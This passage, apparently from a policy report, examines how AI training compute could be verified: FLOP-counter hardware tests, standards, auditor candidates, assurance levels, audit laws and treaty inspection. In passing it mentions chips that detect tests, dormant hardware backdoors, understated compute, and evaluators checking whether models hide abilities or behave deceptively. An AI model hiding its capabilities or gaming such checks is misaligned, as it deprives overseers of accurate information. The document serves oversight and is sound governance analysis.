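4. It compares each total with the true count. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2 × m × k × n operations.
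5. It cuts the power halfway through ten further jobs and reads the counters after the chips restart.

The hardware passes if every total is within 5 per cent of the true count, the average error is within 1 per cent, every signature matches its random number, and no counter decreases.

Matrix multiplication makes a good test because it dominates AI training and the laboratory knows the right answer beforehand. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes 1.1 × 10^12 operations. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation finishes this in about 3 milliseconds, so each job would repeat the multiplication many times. The jobs that use matrices of zeros would expose a counter that estimates operations from energy use, since multiplying zeros takes less energy.

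The average has a stricter limit because steady errors add up, as they do with a power meter. A steady undercount of 5 per cent on 16,000 H100s would hide enough operations in a year to reach the European threshold, and an undercount of 1 per cent would hide a fifth as many.

Running 50 jobs on each of ten chips gives 500 results. If all 500 pass and the results are independent, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate for such jobs is below about 0.6 per cent. But the results are not independent if the manufacturer programs the chip to detect the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and reduce pollution only during it. The laboratory should therefore add jobs from real training programs and keep them secret until the day of the test.

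A chip that passes could still report false totals if someone alters it afterward, so the standard would need a second requirement to address tampering. Like today's signed reports, the counter would also not show which model the operations were used for.

### How a standard becomes binding

Most standards are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. The European Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must show that the method works. If the standards bodies do not produce the standard, the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself.

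European committees began with high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. As of late 2026, no harmonised standard for counting training compute appears to exist, so developers work from the Commission's guidelines. Until a harmonised standard is published, developers of the most advanced models can rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

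The US Commerce Department can require chips to pass a test before export. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, a published test with a pass mark would help the department reject weak location mechanisms. Export controls already define restricted chips by their measured performance.

Government purchasing has given FIPS 140 much of its influence. US law requires federal agencies to use validated modules for sensitive data, and vendors who want that business pay for the tests. The government can also retire an old version of the standard, which in effect pushes federal buyers towards the new one. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* says that FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical on 21 September 2026. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write AI audits into their purchasing rules as well, with the strictest demands for uses such as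 health and defence.

Private buyers can do the same by contract. Card companies use contracts to hold shops to a security standard for payment data, without a law. A bank that rents AI chips could insist on a validated FLOP counter, but it has little reason to care how much compute went into someone else's model. Contracts are therefore more likely to spread standards for protecting data than standards for counting compute.

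Purchasing and export rules apply to the chipmaker. If a chipmaker does not want to produce two versions of a chip, these rules can also affect developers who sell nothing to the government. Those developers would have a working meter in their data centres, but only a law or a treaty could make them show an auditor the readings.

### Who writes the tests, and how fast

The companies with the most to gain from an easy test often know the most about the hardware. DMTF's members come from the computer industry, and Nvidia helped to start Caliptra. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) recognises Nvidia as an inspection body, a status it uses to inspect car systems. These ties don't show that the resulting tests are weak. Industry control does little harm to a protocol such as SPDM, because every maker wants its parts to work with other makers' parts. But a maker benefits if the permitted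 error of a FLOP counter is large, because a loose limit costs less to meet and gives its customers more leeway.

A sensible division would let industry draft the message formats but have regulators and independent laboratories set the pass marks. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that auditors should set their own criteria, not just confirm the ones a company has chosen, and they warn that audits could turn into box-ticking.

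Slow committees and laboratories are a problem even when nobody has a conflict of interest. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025) shows the H100 at a laboratory in October 2025, at least nine months before its certificate. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on an Amazon security engine shows that the module spent 377 days in NIST's queue, 329 of them waiting for a reviewer.

Reviews have since become faster. The queue shrank from 308 entries in June 2026 to 195 in August, according to sec-certs, and Nvidia's Vera module waited only 22 days for a reviewer. By 26 November, NIST had reached certificate 5605, having issued about 40 a month since the H100's certificate. atsec, a testing laboratory, describes an earlier effort to clear the backlog by issuing certificates that carried less assurance and lasted two years instead of the usual five. It also mentions a NIST project to automate part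 of the process. A two-year certificate suits AI chips fairly well, because a new generation arrives about every two years.

A standard set early can also do damage if it fixes a design that engineers then abandon or work around. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of fast chips whose links to other chips carried 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400. A year later, the department dropped link speed from its definition of restricted chips.

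Outcome tests avoid some of this. The sample requirement limits the counter's error but lets the manufacturer choose the circuit, so it would apply equally to reused counters, Petrie's security blocks and a guarantee processor. But a laboratory cannot rule out a backdoor by testing a chip's behavior, because the backdoor may stay inactive until it receives a secret signal. Finding one still requires comparing finished chips with an open design, so an audit standard would need both open specifications and outcome tests.

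Rival national standards are the hardest problem for a treaty. A Chinese inspector has no reason to trust a NIST certificate, because the American and Canadian governments issue it. About 30 countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, but China is not among them. FIPS 140-3 accepts only encryption methods that NIST approves, and these do not include China's.

The split is incomplete. Two Beijing companies had security modules on NIST's laboratory list in November 2026, presumably because they want foreign customers. SPDM lets devices choose between American and Chinese encryption methods, so both countries can use it. A treaty could build on this with one published set of tests, which each government would run in its own laboratory on chips it picks from the other's data centres. The two governments would have to agree on the tests and the pass mark, but neither would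 have to accept the other's certificates.

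## Choosing who does the audit

Even when the tests and pass marks are published, outsiders will believe a result only if they trust whoever ran the test. An auditor needs access to the evidence, the skill to interpret it, independence from the developer and enough staff. For a treaty, the rival state must also accept the auditor. No existing organisation meets all five requirements, and the companies with the best access to the machines tend to gain most from a favourable result.

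### Six kinds of candidate

The table compares the main candidates. Its entries are rough because few of these organisations have examined a developer's hardware on behalf of outsiders.

| Candidate | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Capacity | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Very good for chips they rent out | Strong on hardware | Weak | Large | Poor between rivals |
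| Chipmakers | Good, through firmware and monitoring software | Strongest on their own chips | Weak | Large | Poor between rivals |
| Specialist evaluators | Whatever the developer grants | Strong on models, less so on hardware | Mixed | Small | Untested |
| Accountancy and certification firms | Whatever a contract or law grants | Strong on records and product tests | Formal rules, but the client pays | Large | Good in commerce, untested for treaties |
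| Government institutes | Mostly voluntary | Strong on models and weapons risks | Free of fees, but not of politics | Moderate | Good among allies, poor between rivals |
| International agency | Whatever a treaty grants | Would have to recruit it | Potentially strong | None yet | Potentially the best |

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies protect models from theft, keep records of customers' use, verify what customers claim and cut off those who break the rules. Governments already use banks to check customers' identities and help stop illegal transfers, and airlines to check passengers and turn some away. The best argument for using cloud companies is that they already hold billing and usage data, so a regulator doesn't have to install anything.

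But the largest cloud companies are also in the AI business. Google trains frontier models, Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. A cloud company could find itself certifying a company it partly owns or inspecting a competitor's confidential work. If it also had to cut off offenders, it could lose a customer each time it found a violation. Cloud companies are therefore better suited to supplying records for somebody else to check than to doing the audit themselves.

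A chip's maker knows its counters and firmware best and can also collect data from many owners at once, as Nvidia does with Fleet Intelligence. But the chipmaker would have a conflict of interest, because it would be auditing its own customers, and Nvidia has invested in some of its largest. When Nvidia counted the chips held by one customer, Megaspeed, outsiders had to rely on Nvidia's word for the result.

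Specialist evaluators include METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They have more practice than most candidates at finding dangerous abilities and at noticing when a model hides them. AVERI, which helped to run the double-blind test of a Google model, has experience with confidential audits. The main weakness of specialist evaluators is that they depend on the developer's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant deep access through custom contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. An evaluator that refuses fees can still lose its access if it publishes a finding the developer dislikes.

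These evaluators are also small, and finding people who understand both frontier training and attacks on hardware is harder for them than paying for computing. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the example run of 25 million chip-hours would cost about $75 million, so repeating 0.1 per cent of it would cost about $75,000.

Accountancy firms already count stock, trace transactions and reconcile ledgers, which is similar to checking a chip register or an account of chip-hours. Certification firms such as UL Solutions test products in laboratories and could test a FLOP counter. Both kinds of firm have offices in many countries and long experience with confidential material. But few accountants could tell whether a training program was genuine. The client also usually chooses and pays the firm, and large accountancy firms sell consulting to technology companies.

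Government institutes can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and they don't need the developer's money. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both tested unreleased models, mostly with the developers' voluntary cooperation. But governments have a conflict of interest because they want their own AI industries to succeed. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in 2025, it also told the centre to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which makes it hard for a foreign regulator to treat CAISI as neutral.

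An international agency with staff from many countries would probably be the easiest auditor for rival states to accept, but none exists for AI. One would take years to build, and many of the experts it needed would come from American or Chinese companies.

Since no candidate can do everything, Brundage and colleagues suggest a lead auditor that hires specialists. For the sample claim, an accountancy firm could check the chip-hours against a cloud company's bills. A specialist evaluator could repeat part of the run and set test Y, and a government could look for data centres missing from the developer's list. The lead auditor would have to take responsibility for the whole result. Otherwise, each specialist might assume another had checked a weak point.

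### The four AI Assurance Levels

The word "audited" could describe anything from three weeks of questions to years of inspection. Financial auditors reduce this ambiguity by stating whether they offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) defined by Brundage and colleagues do the same for AI audits.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor can conclude | Evidence about compute | When it could be ready |
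|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; the developer's interface and a few internal documents | The tested system showed no glaring problem | The developer's written statements | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; some access to models' internals, logs and staff | The developer mostly does what it says it does | Records of how it divided its compute; samples of training logs | Early to mid-2026 |
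| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Undisclosed training would probably have come to light | A full account of compute with cryptographic evidence | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams and unannounced inspections | The developer has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Tamper-evident logs, attestation and destructive tests of sample chips | Possibly late 2027 |

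Auditors at the lower two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. For the developer that trained a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24, an AAL-1 auditor would have only the developer's statement about its training. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the reported figure with the compute records and ask about the missing 19 million chip-hours, but a developer that had falsified those records consistently might still pass.

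At the upper two levels, the auditor has to test the records themselves. AAL-3 would use continuous monitoring of compute use and "proof of training", which is cryptographic evidence that links a model to the run that produced it. AAL-4 would add attestation by the hardware, the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering, and rewards for whistleblowers who report compute missing from the accounts. Brundage and colleagues call its results "treaty-grade". AAL-4 would also require several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers, so that a single flaw could not mislead them all.

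Brundage and colleagues recommend only the lower two levels for now, partly because the upper levels need technology that doesn't exist yet. Some assessments already reach AAL-1, and AAL-2 mainly needs agreed methods and ways to protect trade secrets. The other reason is that a higher level takes more of everyone's time and exposes more secrets, which may not be worthwhile where an auditor's mistake would do little harm.

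A low-level audit can mislead customers, who may assume that "audited" means somebody has ruled out cheating. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call an AAL-1 assessment an audit at all. They want every report to state its level and assumptions, and its conclusions to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model.

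The dates for the upper two levels look optimistic, and they depend on large investments starting soon after January 2026. Zero-knowledge proofs of frontier training may not reach a proof of concept before mid-2029, and attestation that can withstand attacks by states still requires research. An AAL-3 audit could begin with weaker evidence, such as chip-hour records and network taps, though the taps are also untested.

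The proposal also comes from people with an interest in its success. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, which promotes such audits, and some co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could carry them out. Readers can easily check the proposal's description of what each level can detect against the methods that level uses, but its forecasts of readiness and of how much auditing the world needs deserve more caution.

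### Who must have an audit, and when

Governments and companies took several steps towards outside audits in 2026, but hardware has little place in any of them.

| Measure | Who it covers | Who examines them | Starting date | Compute and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | A third party that the developer hires | 1 January 2028 for audits | Compute decides who is covered; no duty to audit the figure |
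| California AB 1405 | Auditors | | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Not in the official summary |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state designation | A state agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No mention of either |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | The Commission or experts it appoints | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Compute estimates, but no express right to inspect chips |
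| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | An external auditor | Signed 29 September 2026 | Reported terms concern company controls |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Third parties working inside the company | Pledged September 2026 | Depends on the access each company grants |

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks and met related duties, such as reporting on each new model. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but the Act does not require hardware expertise.

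The Act sets the 10^26 threshold in its definitions, but the auditor checks compliance with a separate section, so the audit does not cover the compute figure that triggers it. A developer that understated its compute could therefore avoid the audit that might have exposed the understatement. An auditor already working in a company has a better chance of noticing an understatement, because it can demand all materials "reasonably necessary" for its task. Some of those materials will concern data centres, since the plan has to cover the security of unreleased weights. The example model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would not trigger an audit.

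State officials may also learn less than the auditor does. The developer can insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and take no notes, and it can redact the final report to protect trade secrets or security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" officials from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

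*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to have an audit among the violations that can lead to a civil penalty, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3 per cent in the EU. Bad publicity may matter more to a large developer than the Illinois penalty.

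California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires developers to hire one. Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits that check compliance with state law. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the state can remove offenders from the register. SB 813, which is voluntary, directs a state agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", with advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

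The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate them. It can request access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. An expert might use this power to request chip-hour records, but the Act has no specific provision for inspecting chips or data centres.

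Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which has no legal force. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nvidia is therefore one of the companies to be audited, which makes it an awkward candidate for auditor.

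Embedded evaluators may learn more in practice because they can ask engineers, for example, why a cluster was busy in a particular month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment. But each company can decide whether its evaluators see cluster schedules, and it can withdraw its voluntary pledge if it dislikes what they find.

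More laws may follow. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the organisations that audit large frontier developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system. Under the Illinois Act, a developer could comply by following a federal law instead, provided that the law required equivalent audits and the state had recognised it.

### Who pays the auditor

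Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. This would probably disqualify Microsoft from auditing OpenAI, or Amazon from auditing Anthropic. The developer may pay its auditor, but the amount may not depend on the audit's result. California's SB 813 has the same rule and allows payment "at reasonable market rates".

Under these rules, auditors still have a strong incentive to please the developer, because the developer chooses whom to hire next year. It is also unclear whether fees for other services count as a financial interest in Illinois. Such fees played a part in the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen's failed auditing of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In 2002, Congress banned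 accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits, which resemble compute audits because the auditor checks a measurement against a legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Normally, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

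The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. It is also easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions than a training run's compute. But compute audits have the same weakness, because a developer whose true figure is just above 10^26 would pay well for a report of 0.99 × 10^26.

Second checks alone may not be enough to keep auditors honest, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an auditor expects $20 million in future fees from a client and would have a 50 per cent chance of losing them if it filed an unwelcome report. Filing that report would then cost it $10 million on average. If an overseer rechecks one audit in ten and always detects a false report, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to make lying unprofitable. Few specialist evaluators could pay that. If a regulator assigned the auditor each year, the report would no longer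 affect future fees, and a much smaller penalty would deter lying.

Levi and colleagues note that Illinois can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act. A similar levy, if legislators approved it, could pay auditors whom the state assigned. But there are few qualified auditors. If only three organisations can examine a frontier training run and two of them advise the developer, the state can assign only one without a conflict of interest.

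The prospect of a job can influence an auditor as much as fees do. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version includes a general ban on relationships that could impair auditors' independence, but it prohibits them from seeking or negotiating a job only while they take part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the developer days after finishing the audit. Brundage and colleagues would require waiting periods in both directions.

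### Accreditation, liability and an "auditor of auditors"

California has separate laws for permitting auditors to work and for checking their skill. Registration under AB 1405 identifies an auditor and subjects it to rules of conduct. SB 813 requires auditors to demonstrate expertise to be designated, and requires the agency to write procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of AB 1405's reporting and independence rules because a state board already regulates them. Exempting them from independence rules is reasonable, but an accountancy licence does not show that its holder can read an attestation report.

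Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with specialities. A hardware speciality could require candidates to find a planted error in chip-hour records or to spot an altered chip in a sample.

Accreditors check an auditor before it starts work, so somebody also needs to check the work afterwards. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The board is a non-profit corporation under government supervision that inspects accountancy firms and re-examines some of their audits. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so its funding doesn't depend on the firms it inspects.

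The PCAOB's results suggest established professions also need checking. In its 2024 inspections, it found serious deficiencies in 39 per cent of the audits it reviewed, and in 20 per cent of those by the four largest firms. Such a deficiency means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, not that the accounts were wrong. The board concentrates on risky audits, so the average audit is probably better.

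Some evidence suggests that this oversight works. Phillip Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), compared foreign auditors in countries that admitted the American inspectors with those in countries that did not. Auditors exposed to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that the possibility of inspection is enough to make auditors more willing to report problems.

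Liability gives an auditor another reason to be careful, but too much of it would drive small evaluators out of the market. The Illinois penalties that Levi and colleagues describe fall on the developer. Someone who relied on an audit report might sue the auditor for missing a false compute figure, and without an agreed standard of care neither side could predict the outcome. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, while still leaving victims someone to sue.

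Legislators also have to decide whether an audit should protect the developer in court. Under an early version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. That would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This seems the better rule while auditors have no tested way to detect a false compute figure.

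### Mutual inspection or a third-party agency

Rival states cannot rely on a shared court or licensing board, and this has caused problems even for ordinary financial audits. China refused for years to let the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspect accountancy firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. It agreed in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Few AI treaties would give one country such an easy way to put pressure on another.

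States can inspect each other or appoint a third party, and they have done both in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under a 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range missiles. Each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept its inspections only at civilian sites they offer, and it has never verified the size of the American or Russian arsenal. Mutual inspection is therefore the closer precedent for an agreement between the two leading AI powers.

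| | Mutual inspection | Third-party agency |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the result | Each state believes its own inspectors | Each state has to trust the agency's staff and methods |
| Risk to secrets | High, because the inspectors work for a rival | Lower, though staff may secretly work for a government |
| Value to other countries | Limited, since they see only what the two sides publish | High, if the agency reports to all members |
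| Speed | Fast once both sides agree | Slow, because members must build and fund an institution |
| Typical way to fail | One side stops visits in a political dispute | The agency lacks access, or members block action |

In mutual inspection, rivals inspect each other, so the inspectors badly want to find a violation. They can also use their own intelligence to decide where to look without sharing it. But they would also like to learn how their rival trains its models. Strict limits on what information can leave the site, such as allowing only yes-or-no answers from a trusted cluster, are therefore more important in mutual inspection than in an inspection by an agency.

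Mutual inspection can also stop suddenly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

A quota of 18 visits a year would be small for AI. If a state had a hypothetical 300 declared data centres, random selection would give each site a 6 per cent chance of a visit in any year. Inspectors would need to choose sites using other evidence, such as unexplained power use, or leave tamper-evident equipment to record what happened between visits.

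A permanent agency can handle more sites. The IAEA applies safeguards at roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations, about as many as the highest estimate of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. But it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, even though part of the programme was at a site where its inspectors regularly visited declared nuclear material. The agency later gained wider rights to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that accept them. States can also expel inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002 and 2009, or reject individual ones, as Iran did with several experienced inspectors in 2023. An AI agency would be even more vulnerable to such rejections at first, because it would have few people who could recognise a falsified training run.

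Argentina and Brazil have combined the two approaches. Since the early 1990s, their joint agency has sent each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear sites, while the IAEA checks both countries. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, with American and Chinese teams inspecting each other's data centres and a third party taking part and reporting to other countries. Cankaya's evaluation environment is already designed around a similar division, with separate machines for the prover, the verifier and a third party. The two states could start with mutual visits while the third party recruited and trained its staff.

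The United States and China have not agreed to anything of this kind. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments would hold talks on advanced AI, and in September Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel lets one government warn the other about an accident, but doesn't let it count the other's chips or examine a training run.
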